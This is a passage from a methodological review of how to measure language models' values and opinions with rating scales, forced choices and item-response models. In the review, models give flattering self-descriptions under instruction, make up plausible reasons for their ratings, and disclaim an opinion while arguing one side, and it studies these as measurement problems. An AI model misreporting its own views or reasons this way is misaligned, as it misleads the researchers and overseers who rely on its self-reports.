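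The researchers left out a middle category partly because people choose it for many different reasons, and partly because of a 2005 finding by Robert Johns. He found that a middle option makes answers more valid on subjects where many people are truly neutral, but less valid on polarising ones. Most people have a side on a polarising subject, so the midpoint mainly lets them avoid revealing it.

That second reason doesn't carry over well to language models, because the researcher is trying to find out whether they have a side. Leaving out the middle option also makes "prefer not to answer" cover both balanced replies and refusals, which are quite different. Only 6 of the 100 invalid answers that Röttger and colleagues read were plain refusals.

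### What a forced answer has to survive

A forced answer should count as a leaning only if it stays on the same side of the issue when the researcher repeats the question, paraphrases it, reverses the order of the options and negates the statement. Each test catches inconsistencies that the others can miss.

| What determines the answer | Repetition | Paraphrase | Reversed order | Negated statement |
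|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaning | Same side | Same side | Same side | Same side |
| Chance | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| A preferred place in the list | Same side | Same side | Switches | Switches |
| A habit of agreeing or disagreeing | Same side | Same side | Same side | Switches |
| The exact wording | Same side | May switch | Same side | May switch |

The negated statement has to be a true negation, such as "The rich are not too highly taxed", because a moderate can reasonably reject both of two opposite statements but not both a statement and its negation.

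The number of versions matters too. A model that picks sides at random will take the same side in all four versions of a question one time in eight, so about 8 of the 62 compass propositions would look stable by chance. With ten versions, the expected number falls to about 0.1.

Debevc and colleagues come closest to applying all four tests. They varied the instructions and the order, and the quiz contains statements that point in both directions, which partly substitutes for negating each one. But they report averages over the whole quiz, and the tests are most useful for individual statements, because a model can have a leaning on one question and none on another. Röttger and colleagues found contradictions concentrated in a subset of the propositions, while on others the models gave the same answer under every paraphrase.

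An answer can also pass these tests when the model gave it only because it had to choose. Averaged over both orders and three repetitions, GPT-4o's answers showed an unequal valuation of lives by country, which vanished when Khan and colleagues offered "no preference". A consistent tie-breaking rule would produce this result. For example, someone who has to pick between two charities she thinks are equally good may always pick the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. Her choice would stay the same if the question were repeated, paraphrased or asked with the options reversed.

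Two further checks can expose a tie-breaker. The researcher can put the neutral option back, as Khan and colleagues did, or make the losing option slightly better and see whether the choice reverses. If saving one extra life reverses it, the original preference was very weak. Models abstained very often from the abstract comparisons Mahajan and colleagues gave them, so there may be many such ties.

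### Systems that have to choose

The best argument for forcing a choice is that many systems can't stay neutral. A model that moderates posts must remove each one or leave it up, and a model that screens job applications must put someone first. If the screening model consistently ranks one kind of applicant lower, that affects people even if the model gives every value statement a neutral 3. Even an unstable answer is worth knowing about in these settings, because a model that is influenced by list order will treat applicants differently depending on where they appear.

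This argument supports forcing the model to make the decision it will face in use, which may have little to do with a questionnaire. Debevc and colleagues gave their models political personas, which moved the larger ones by several points on the compass. They then had the models classify posts as hate speech. The personas had only a modest effect on the classifications, which depended more on the model's size and the group under attack.

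Even when the decision is realistic, a model's answers can change with the amount of information it gets or the language of the prompt. In Barmettler's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on nearly all the Swiss referendums when it had only a short summary in German, but on 13% when it had the full official booklet. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh. Röttger and colleagues recommend making only local claims from results like these. An auditor could report that Mistral Large usually rejects proposals when it reads a short summary in German, but not that it opposes change.

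## Correcting questionnaires that use rating scales

Researchers can deal with neutral scores by changing the questionnaire or how they analyse the answers. In the Lithuanian workplace survey, telling models to use the whole scale recovered only part of the missing spread, so the remedies below don't rely on such instructions. Most of these remedies come from research on people.

| Remedy | Explanation it addresses | Tried on language models? |
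|---|---|---|
| Separate "no view" and "it depends" answers | Moderation | Partly, but rarely on rating scales |
| A follow-up question after midpoint answers | Moderation, training | Apparently not |
| Equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items | Artefact | Yes |
| Both answer orders, reported separately | Artefact | Both orders often, but usually averaged |
| The full distribution of answers | Artefact | Yes, mostly with personas |
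| Response-tree models | Artefact | Apparently not |
| Centring each respondent's answers | Artefact | Effect on neutral scores apparently untested |
| Anchoring vignettes | Satisficing, artefact | Apparently not |
| Items with an uncontroversial extreme answer | Satisficing, artefact | Only indirectly |

### Adding "no view" and "it depends"

Moderates, people with no opinion and people whose answer depends on the case may all choose a midpoint worded "neither agree nor disagree". A researcher can separate these groups by offering "I have no view on this" and "It depends on the circumstances" as options outside the scale. *Middle alternatives revisited*, the British study of hidden don't-knows, recommends keeping a midpoint as well, because some people really are in the middle, but doubts that "neither" is the right label. "My view is in between" would be clearer.

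Researchers have tried only parts of this on models. Mahajan and colleagues combined "it depends" and "I cannot decide" in one option, and had models compare values instead of rating statements. Rupprecht and colleagues included "don't know" in their standard list and removed it in one condition. Removing it left the distribution of answers exactly the same on 81% of the questions for Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, but on only 11% for the two smallest Llama models. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with opinions, because "don't know" was normally last in the list, and removing it moved one end of the scale into the position that models favour.

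Adding an extra option can also lead models to choose it when they could have answered correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested three models on true-or-false questions with known answers. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time, often on questions they had answered correctly without it. Replacing the answer words with the letters A, B and C made little difference for most models. But on multiple-choice science and medicine questions, the extra option had only small effects. Rating a value statement, like answering a true-or-false question, means judging a single claim, so the larger effect may well carry over.

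People don't always use the extra option as intended either. On the British question about the European Commission, those who chose it would otherwise have taken a side rather than chosen the midpoint.

A researcher should therefore give the questionnaire with and without the extra options, vary their place in the list, and report how often the model chose them. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future studies model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

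### Asking why the model chose the midpoint

*Middle alternatives revisited* recommends asking people who choose the midpoint whether they have no opinion or hold a middle position, even though this follow-up makes interviews longer and more expensive. With a language model, the follow-up takes one more prompt, but nobody seems to have tried it.

A version for models would need more possible answers than the British one. The model should be able to reply that the rating depends on circumstances, which would suggest the moderation explanation; that it avoids taking sides on such subjects, which would suggest the training explanation; or that the prompt offered no better option, which would suggest the artefact explanation.

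The reason a model gives for its rating may be wrong. The model produces the reason after the rating, and post-training can shape the two separately. A chatbot that has learned to say it has no opinions may give that as its reason for choosing the midpoint, whatever the actual cause. Similarly, some models in Röttger and colleagues' study disclaimed an opinion while arguing for one side.

Researchers could check whether a model's reasons explain its ratings by asking for a reason after every rating. If the model says "I have no opinion" as often after a 4 as after a 3, that reason doesn't explain the 3. Researchers could also start a new conversation and tell the model that it had rated a statement 3 when it had rated it 4. If the model readily explains the false rating, it is making up a plausible reason, and it may do the same for its real ratings.

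A stated reason that passes these checks is still best treated as a prediction about the model's other answers. If the reason is that the rating depends on circumstances, the rating should change when the researcher supplies them. If the reason is that gun control is too divisive, the model should still give non-neutral ratings on uncontroversial subjects.

### Balanced keying and both answer orders

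Balanced keying cancels a habit of agreeing, but it doesn't detect central tendency bias. To address this, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reported each model's share of midpoint answers, share of endpoint answers, and index of acquiescence. They calculated the index by averaging the forward and reverse-keyed answers before flipping any of them.

Value questionnaires are harder to balance than personality questionnaires. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (Lim, Song and colleagues, 2025) generated new statements for both kinds of questionnaire, half of them reversed. Agreeing with a reversed extraversion statement indicates introversion, but achievement has no opposite value, so a reversed achievement statement can only be a claim that achievement matters little. People who value achievement moderately and reject both the original and the reversed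 statements would then seem to have a habit of disagreeing.

Lim and colleagues also gave every statement to their simulated respondents twice, once with the answers running from high to low and once from low to high, and used the mean of the two ratings as the score. This suited their aim of finding statements whose ratings track the intended trait, but in a study of neutrality the mean could hide a position bias.

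It is safer to report the score from each order of the scale before giving the average, along with the share of statements on which both orders put the model on the same side. The average is easy to interpret where the two orders agree, but where they disagree, reporting the scores separately reveals the position bias without recovering the model's underlying view.

### Eight ways to get an answer from a model

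How a researcher reads a model's answer can also affect how neutral it looks. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. The models played real respondents to four political surveys. Three were about how people had voted in an American or German election. The fourth is more relevant here because it had seven questions about social and cultural change, each with five ordered answers.

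The table shows two of the results. Agreement is how consistently the larger models (32 to 70 billion parameters) gave the same answer when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with index labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows, for the five-point questions, how much closer to or further from the human distribution each method was than the first method, whose estimated distance was about 0.07.

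| How the researcher gets the answer | Agreement | Change in distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the probabilities of the first word | 0.27 | – |
| Does the same, but allows only valid answers | 0.53 | +0.008 |
| Reads the probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 | +0.002 |
| Makes the model write a valid answer | 0.74 | +0.012 |
| Makes the model reason, then write a valid answer | 0.69 | −0.010 |
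| Makes the model write a probability for every answer | 0.60 | −0.016 |
| Has the model classify its own free-text reply | 0.76 | −0.001 |
| Has the model turn its free-text reply into probabilities | 0.69 | −0.006 |

Reading the probabilities of the first word is one of the most popular methods, but it gave unstable answers. Ahnert and colleagues advise against all three methods that use these probabilities.

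Making the model write a single valid answer was much more stable and worked best for predicting how individuals had voted. But on the five-point questions, it reproduced the spread of human answers worse than the first-word probabilities did. Having the model write a probability for every answer matched that spread best. Turning on reasoning in two Qwen 3 models didn't consistently help.

A full distribution is more informative than a single answer, which discards most of what the model predicts. Suppose a model gives one employee a 40% chance of answering 3 and a 30% chance each of answering 4 and 5. It gives another a 40% chance of answering 3 and a 30% chance each of answering 1 and 2. The most likely answer is 3 for both, although the first has a 60% chance of agreeing and the second a 60% chance of disagreeing. A study that keeps only the most frequent answer, like Wightman and colleagues',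 can't distinguish these cases.

The distribution also needs its own scoring method. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns ability tests, points out that a chosen option and the probabilities of all the options are different kinds of observation. A statistical model designed for one may not suit the other.

It's less clear what a written distribution means when the model answers as itself. When it writes "a 40% chance of 3", it is forecasting its own answers and could be wrong. Repeating the question in different wordings and both orders produces a distribution of actual answers instead. Ahnert and colleagues studied only personas and did not test removing the midpoint. They say it remains to be shown whether their results apply to studies of models' own alignment.

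When models simulate survey respondents, more detailed profiles can make them choose middle answers less often. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated answers to a question about how much risk people take with their savings. The answers clustered less in the middle and were closer to real people's when the profiles included survey answers than when they contained only demographics. On numerical questions, letting the model give any number from 0 to 100, rather than only multiples of ten, made the distribution of answers smoother, but the answers were still too low on average.

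### Treating the midpoint as a separate decision

An average treats 3 as a quantity halfway between 2 and 4. Response-tree models treat the choice of 3 as a decision of its own. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) describes them as breaking an answer down into a series of mental questions. For a five-point scale, *Validity of Three IRT Models* uses three:

1. Is the answer the midpoint?
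2. If it isn't, does the respondent agree or disagree?
3. Is that agreement or disagreement extreme?

An answer of 3 means "yes" to the first question, and the other two are skipped. An answer of 5 means "no" to the first, "agree" to the second and "yes" to the third.

Suppose a model rates one statement 100 times, in several wordings and both orders. It answers 2 eight times, 3 sixty times, 4 twenty-eight times and 5 four times. The average is

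(8 × 2 + 60 × 3 + 28 × 4 + 4 × 5) / 100 = 3.28.

This looks like near-neutrality with a slight positive lean. The tree gives a midpoint share of 60/100, or 0.60. Of the other 40 answers, 32 are positive, which is 80%, and 4 are extreme, which is 10%. Very different sets of answers can have the same average:

| 100 answers | Average | Midpoint share | Positive share of the rest | Extreme share of the rest |
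|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at 2, 60 at 3, 28 at 4, 4 at 5 | 3.28 | 0.60 | 80% | 10% |
| 72 at 3, 28 at 4 | 3.28 | 0.72 | 100% | 0% |
| 43 at 1, 57 at 5 | 3.28 | 0 | 57% | 100% |

How strongly the first model supports the statement depends on what its 60 midpoint answers mean. If the researcher treats them as unknown, positive support could range from 32%, if none of them reflect a positive leaning, to 92%, if all of them do. The 80% figure holds for all 100 answers only if the leanings behind the midpoint answers split the same way as the other 40 answers. That assumption is risky because the model may choose the midpoint for the wordings where its leaning is weaker or reversed.

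A reliable follow-up question would narrow the range. If it showed that 50 of the 60 midpoint answers expressed a view in the middle, only ten would remain unknown, and positive support would be between 32% and 42%.

### Estimating a midpoint habit

With many respondents and statements, researchers can estimate a separate equation for each question in the tree. In a simple version, the probability that respondent i chooses the midpoint for statement j is

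P(midpoint) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(η_i + d_j)))

where η_i is the respondent's tendency to choose the midpoint and d_j is how strongly the statement invites that answer. This provides the midpoint term that the keying equations lack.

The equation can't show how often a respondent ought to choose the midpoint. Adding 1 to every η and subtracting 1 from every d leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between respondents can be interpreted. A researcher would therefore have to analyse many models together, or models and people, and could conclude only that one favours the midpoint more than another.

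A simple tree also mixes views with habits, because it attributes every midpoint answer to response style, even when a moderate chooses the midpoint to express her view. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) addresses this problem by letting the trait affect every decision in the tree. The paper illustrates the method with 477 people's ratings of eight statements about how well they monitor and understand their own thinking.

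Meiser and colleagues used a six-point scale, so their tree first separates agreement from disagreement and then separates the two mildest answers from the rest. For one of the two traits they measured, the average weight was 2.96 in the first decision, 2.02 in the choice of a mild answer and 1.32 in the choice of an extreme one. The trait therefore still considerably influenced choices that would be attributed entirely to habit under a simpler tree. They caution against reading too much into the differences between the weights, since peculiarities of individual statements could also produce them. As expected, correcting for the two habits amplified some people's trait estimates and shrank others'.

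In people, a tree can separate a trait from the effects of the answer format. *Measuring response styles in Likert items* (Bockenholt, 2017) compared three formats for measuring people's need for structure, and found that the trait measures were similar across formats while the response-style effects differed. This may not hold for models, because in Lu and colleagues' experiments, switching from a rating scale to two options moved some of the models' answers to the opposite side, and a tree can't restore the original direction.

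Researchers have applied related statistical methods to language models. Wachter and colleagues' two-stage analysis has the same form as a tree, with declining to answer in place of the midpoint. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) used a graded response model to score seven-point ratings from language models playing personas. For each statement, the graded response model estimates six thresholds, which mark how much of a trait a respondent needs before giving the next higher rating, and the gaps between them can be uneven. But all respondents share the same thresholds for a statement, so the standard version has no term for an individual respondent's preference for the middle.

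Even a well-fitted tree addresses only the artefact explanation, by preventing opposite answers from averaging into a neutral score. It can't distinguish between a shortcut, a trained habit and a moderate view, because all three can produce the same midpoint answer.

### Centring each respondent's answers

Schwartz recommends centring to correct for differences in how respondents use the rating scale. The researcher averages all of a respondent's ratings and subtracts that average from the respondent's score on each value. The resulting scores show how much each value matters to the respondent relative to the others.

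Suppose three models answer on a six-point scale, where 6 means that a value is very important:

| | Power | Security | Benevolence | Average | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Model C | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 |

Model B rates every value one point higher than model A does. Centring removes this difference, so the two end up with identical scores. Model C ranks the values in the same order but uses much less of the scale. Centring doesn't change this narrow spread, so model C's priorities still look weak even if they aren't.

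Dividing each centred score by the respondent's standard deviation would make all three models identical. It would also make trivial differences look like strong priorities. If a model rates everything between 3.4 and 3.6 because of random variation, its scores would look as decisive as model A's. The calculation is impossible for a model that gives every item the same number, because the standard deviation is zero.

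Centring also removes the information needed to judge overall neutrality. Every respondent's centred ratings average zero, so they can't show whether a model considers all the values important or none of them. The method suits Schwartz's questionnaires, which measure the relative importance of values. On a list of political statements, a high average may mean that the model agrees with most of them, and in that case subtracting it would remove part of the model's opinion.

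### Finding out how a model uses the scale

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fictional people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Survey researchers use them to compare people who interpret "very important" or "agree" differently. For example, a questionnaire about concern for nature might describe Anna, who has given up flying and driving, Ben, who recycles when it is convenient, and Carl, who thinks environmental worries are a waste of time.

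| | Anna | Ben | Carl | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Model E | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both models rate their own concern for nature at 4, but model D gives Anna the same rating as itself, while model E rates itself between Anna and Ben. Comparing each model's self-rating with its ratings of the characters corrects for model D's narrower use of the scale.

The method assumes that respondents use the scale the same way for themselves and for the characters, and that they all understand the descriptions alike. The first assumption is doubtful for language models, because a developer may train a model to withhold its own opinions but not its judgments of Anna's. If a model rated Anna 5, Carl 1 and itself 3, the correction would place it level with Ben, although it might only be withholding its view. Its ratings of Anna and Carl would still show that it doesn't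 avoid the ends of the scale in general.

A simpler check is to include statements with an uncontroversial extreme answer, such as "It is acceptable to torture animals for fun" and "Parents should feed their young children". If a model answers 1 and 5 to these but 3 to statements about abortion or taxes, it has no general habit of choosing the middle. The most likely explanations are then that it was trained to be neutral on contested subjects or that it has a moderate or undecided view, though it may also be taking a shortcut only on difficult questions. This check can't show which explanation is right. The researcher should put each statement in a fresh conversation, since extreme statements in the same prompt could make the contested ones look mild by comparison.

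The ten models in Huang's study would probably pass this check, since their stances on moral dilemmas covered the whole range. The models that gave the same number for every item in Meyer and colleagues' study would probably fail it. Neither study deliberately combined uncontroversial and contested value statements.

Statements with obvious answers can also provide a rough correction for a model that shrinks all its answers toward the centre. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 5, the model averages 4.5 when the obvious answer is 5 and 1.5 when the obvious answer is 1. Its answers are 75% as far from the midpoint as they should be, so a rating of 3.6 on a contested statement would become 3 + 0.6/0.75 = 3.8. This correction assumes that the model shrinks contested and uncontested answers equally, and it leaves a rating of exactly 3 unchanged.

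## Replacing ratings with choices between statements

A forced-choice pair replaces the rating scale with two statements, such as "I stay loyal to my friends" and "I make my own decisions", and the respondent picks the one that fits better. Employers use these pairs, and blocks of three or four statements, in personality tests for job applicants, who have good reasons to make themselves look better than they are. Researchers have only recently tried this format on language models.

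### What a comparison removes

Suppose a respondent would rate both statements 4. In a pair she still has to rank them, and her choice can reveal an order that the ratings hid. To see why, write u for how strongly she endorses a statement, and suppose that her rating, before she rounds it to a whole number, is

3 + s(u − 3) + b

where b is a preference for high numbers and s is below 1 if she shrinks her answers toward the midpoint. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.4, endorsements of 4.6 and 3.8 become 4.2 and 3.8, and both round to 4. The difference between the two unrounded ratings is s(u₁ − u₂). The preference for high numbers cancels out, and the shrinking makes the difference smaller without reversing it. If she picks the statement she endorses more, neither habit affects her choice.

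*How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) lists other problems that comparisons avoid, such as respondents interpreting "agree strongly" differently. But a comparison only cancels habits that affect both statements equally. If post-training has made a model cautious about abortion but not about honesty, that caution alone will bias the model towards the honesty statement when the two subjects are paired.

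A comparison also shows which statement a model prefers, but not whether it agrees with either. A model that prefers "Abortion should be legal" to "The rich should pay more tax" may accept both statements or reject both. Comparisons are therefore better for measuring how a model prioritizes values than for measuring its positions on policies.

### Why counting choices is not enough

The obvious way to score pairs, giving a value one point each time the respondent picks its statement, doesn't measure how strongly the respondent endorses that value. Suppose one model endorses security, achievement and benevolence with strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and another with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. If each pair appears once, both models pick security twice, achievement once and benevolence never. The first model endorses benevolence as strongly as the second endorses security, but the first scores 0 for benevolence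 and the second scores 2 for security.

Psychologists call scores like these ipsative because they sum to the same total for every respondent. Researchers can use them to rank the values within one model, but not to tell which of two models gives more weight to security. The fixed total also distorts correlations. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain that if a questionnaire has k scales with equal variances, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1). That is −0.5 for three scales and about −0.11 for Schwartz's ten values, regardless of how the values are related.

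Correlations between value scores and outside measures are also distorted, because each measure's covariances with the value scores must sum to zero. If a researcher compared 50 models' value scores with how often the models refuse requests, a positive covariance between refusals and one value would force a negative covariance between refusals and at least one other value.

Like centred ratings, these scores do no harm if the question is only what one model puts first.

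### Thurstonian item response theory

Comparing respondents requires a model of how they choose. Mazeika and colleagues' method gave each outcome its own utility. Thurstonian item response theory also links the utilities to traits that several statements measure. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) describe the theory in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* as follows.

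1. Each statement has a latent utility for the respondent, t_i = μ_i + λ_i η_a + ε_i. Here μ_i is the statement's general appeal, η_a is the respondent's level of trait a, λ_i is how strongly the statement reflects that trait, and ε_i is noise.
2. The respondent picks statement i over statement k if t_i − t_k is zero or more.
3. If the noise follows a bell curve, with variances ψ_i² and ψ_k², the probability of picking i is

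P(i over k) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_k + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²) )

4. The researcher fits this equation to many respondents' choices at once and estimates each respondent's trait levels on a common scale.

Some researchers replace the bell curve with a logistic curve, which gives nearly identical results in practice according to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021). In one logistic version, the difference between the utilities is divided by √2. If the first statement has a utility of 1.2 and the second 0.5, the scaled difference is

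(1.2 − 0.5) / √2 = 0.7 / 1.414 = 0.495

If the threshold is zero, so that neither statement has any further advantage, the probability of choosing the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.495)), or 62%. Adding 1 to both utilities would not change this probability.

Choices can reveal absolute trait levels when some pairs combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one, for which λ is negative. Suppose every λ is 1 or −1. A choice between two forward-keyed statements depends on η_a − η_b, while a choice in a mixed pair depends on η_a + η_b. A respondent with trait levels of 2 and 1 and another with levels of 1 and 0 both have a difference of 1, but their sums are 3 and 1. Researchers therefore need pairs of both kinds.

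Mixed pairs tend to have an obviously better answer. Few respondents who want to make a good impression would choose "I ignore other people's problems" over "I finish what I start". Pairing only statements keyed in the same direction avoids this problem, but in Schulte and colleagues' simulations, questionnaires built this way gave partly ipsative scores, even with 30 traits. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019) advise against using these models where people are motivated to fake, unless the test measures a sizable number of traits, and ten values may well be too few.

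### Honest and flattering answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) is the most careful test of pairs on language models. It examined whether choosing between paired personality statements limits socially desirable responding. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of the statements from 1 to 9. As a check, the two models also rated 100 adjectives, and these ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

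The researchers then selected 30 pairs of statements that measured different traits but were almost equally desirable. The largest gap in desirability within a pair was 0.18 points. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another was "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties".

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as 50 invented personas. The researchers assigned each persona levels of the five main personality traits, so they knew what profile its answers should produce. For every persona, the models rated the 60 statements separately and judged the 30 pairs. They did both twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a really good impression.

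For each model and trait, Okada and colleagues divided the average change in the personas' scores by the standard deviation of the changes. Nine models and five traits give 45 results.

| | Ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per questionnaire | 60 | 30 |
| Significant shifts toward a good impression | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Correlation with the assigned profiles | Often higher | Mostly 0.5 or above |

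The matched pairs greatly reduced the shift but recovered the profiles somewhat less well. Okada and colleagues suggest using ratings when a persona has no reason to make a good impression, and matched pairs for audits and surveys of values, where it may have such a reason.

The pairs produced half as many answers as the ratings, and Okada and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it harder to recover the profiles from the pairs. Having fewer answers may also have made the shift look smaller, because it makes the scores noisier and so increases the standard deviation by which they divided the shift.

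The matched statements in each of the 30 pairs describe either the desirable ends of their traits or the undesirable ends. If a persona became more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, open and calm by similar amounts, its choices would therefore hardly change. The instruction to make a good impression produced this kind of shift in the ratings. It affects the choices less largely because the pairs contain little information about the overall level of the desirable traits, so they could also miss a real difference of that kind between two models.

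### The midpoint inside the pairs

These results provide little evidence about central tendency bias, because the response scale for each pair had a midpoint. The models answered on a seven-point scale from "LEFT statement describes me much more accurately" to the same phrase for the right statement, with "About the same" at 4. A model that tends to choose the middle could answer 4 to every pair, and its estimated profile would then be nearly flat.

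A binary version, with only "left" and "right", would rule out that answer and remove differences in how readily models choose "much more" over "slightly more". But it could not record real ties or the strength of each preference. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) cites research on people in which graded comparisons were about as valid as binary ones and more reliable.

Repeating a binary question can recover some information about the strength of a preference. A model that picks the first statement 62 times out of 100 shows a weaker preference than one that picks it 95 times. However, many models give nearly the same answer every time, and for them repetition shows only which statement they prefer. Researchers then have to estimate the strength by comparing each statement with many others. A graded scale without "About the same" would be a reasonable compromise. Giving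 models the same pairs with and without that option would show how much it affects their profiles.

### Ranking three statements at a time

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) removed the midpoint by making models rank statements in blocks of three. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, judged how similar 120 personality statements were to their nature as an AI. The statements in each block measured different traits and were within two points of one another on a ten-point desirability scale. Each model ranked every block six times, once for each possible order of the statements, and also rated the statements separately from 1 to 7.

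The researchers calculated a consistency index for each format, on which 1 is perfect.

| Model | Rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The two columns measure different things. The index for rankings is the share of presentation orders in which a model ranked two statements the way it did most often. It can't fall below 0.5, which is the score of a model that ranks purely by position, and a model that ranks at random would average about 0.66. The index for ratings measures how closely forward and reverse-keyed answers agree after the reverse-keyed ones are flipped. A model that rated everything 4 would get a perfect 1, so on this index the most extreme central tendency bias looks like complete consistency.

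The table is still informative about each format. The better models' rankings mostly stayed the same after reordering, so their choices didn't depend only on position. Llama 3.1 8B's 0.33 means its forward and flipped reverse-keyed ratings were about 4.7 points apart on average, which would happen if it gave nearly every statement a 6 or 7.

Li and colleagues conclude that forced-choice rankings distinguish models better than ratings do and are less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They varied the temperature only for the rankings, so their experiment doesn't support the claim about sensitivity. The claim that rankings distinguish models better is also doubtful. GPT-3.5-turbo's profile stood out in the ratings but looked much like the other models' in the rankings, so a response style may partly explain why it stood out.

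The scoring also forces trade-offs between traits. The top statement in a block earned +1, the middle one 0 and the bottom one −1, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. When all three statements are keyed the same way, these points always sum to zero. All the models scored much lower on extraversion in the rankings than in the ratings, and Li and colleagues take the lower scores to be closer to a language model's true nature. But a model that ranks conscientious and agreeable statements first must rank something else last, which could also explain the low extraversion scores. The researchers also repeated the question when a model ranked all three statements equally, so a model could not answer that all three fit equally well.

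### Comparisons designed for values

A few researchers have used comparisons to measure values. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* uses forced choice to measure people's values and scores the answers with Thurstonian item response theory. For language models, *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied a Thurstonian model to choices about educational principles. The options could differ in how desirable they sounded in both Mazeika and colleagues' outcome pairs and the abstract comparisons that Mahajan and colleagues ran with and without abstention. No one seems to have built a set of value pairs for language models that is both matched on desirability and scored with a trait model.

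In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared many values at once with a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements into columns that each hold a fixed number. They wrote 140 value statements based on Schwartz's theory and had 35 people sort them into nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest). Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and the researchers used the ranks to place the statements in the columns.

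The middle column always holds 28 statements, or 20%, so a model can't overuse or avoid the middle. This rules out central tendency bias in the scores. Every respondent also has the same average and spread, so the sort can't show that one model holds its values more weakly than another. The resulting order of statements depended noticeably on the wording of the prompt.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ratings and choices agree, using 5,144 situations from four collections of dilemmas and 35 versions of open-weight models. The models rated each possible response separately on a six-level scale, chose between responses shown in both orders, and wrote a free answer without seeing the options. Among the 17 versions with enough usable data, the median version chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half.

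The researchers also used an automatic scorer to rank ten values from each kind of evidence. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. In these results, choices predicted what a model wrote only slightly better than ratings did. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the scorer found values in too few texts for any of these comparisons to meet the study's standard.

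### Position bias in pairs

Forced choice can replace one bias with another, as a survey methodologist quoted in *GYROval* warns. When a model chooses between two statements, the new bias is most likely to be a preference for one position or label. Chetvergov and colleagues found a significant position effect in all 18 model versions that had enough data to test for one. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second.

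As with rating scales, averaging over both orders can make a position bias look like neutrality. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) measured how often this happens in current models by giving nine models 18 value dilemmas 40 times each, with the labels swapped in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time in both arrangements.

Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of dilemmas on which the letter a model usually picks stays the same after the options are swapped. An indifferent model would keep the same letter by chance on about 34% of dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it on 61% and DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 18. When the researchers accessed the models differently and turned on reasoning, both figures fell to 22%, and the choices became much more one-sided.

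Won and colleagues regard the original near-neutral scores as invalid, but models also tend to choose by position when they have little preference. Most of the change in Claude Opus 4.8's one-sidedness came from replacing Anthropic's command-line client with direct access, before reasoning was turned on. Researchers should therefore report the software they used as well as the order of the options.

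### Allowing ties

If a questionnaire allows "equal" as an answer, the researcher doesn't have to discard the ties or split them between the options. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes several models that treat a tie as a third outcome. In one, which Davidson proposed in 1970, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

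first : second : tie = e^(u₁) : e^(u₂) : ν e^((u₁ + u₂)/2)

where ν measures how readily the respondent declares a tie. With the utilities from the earlier example, 1.2 and 0.5, the results are:

| ν | First | Second | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| 4 | 23% | 12% | 65% |

In both rows, the first statement is chosen about twice as often as the second. A respondent who often declares ties can therefore have the same priorities as one who rarely does, and the model estimates priorities separately from the tendency to declare ties. *EigenBench* (2025), in which language models judge one another's replies, estimates a separate tie tendency for each judge.

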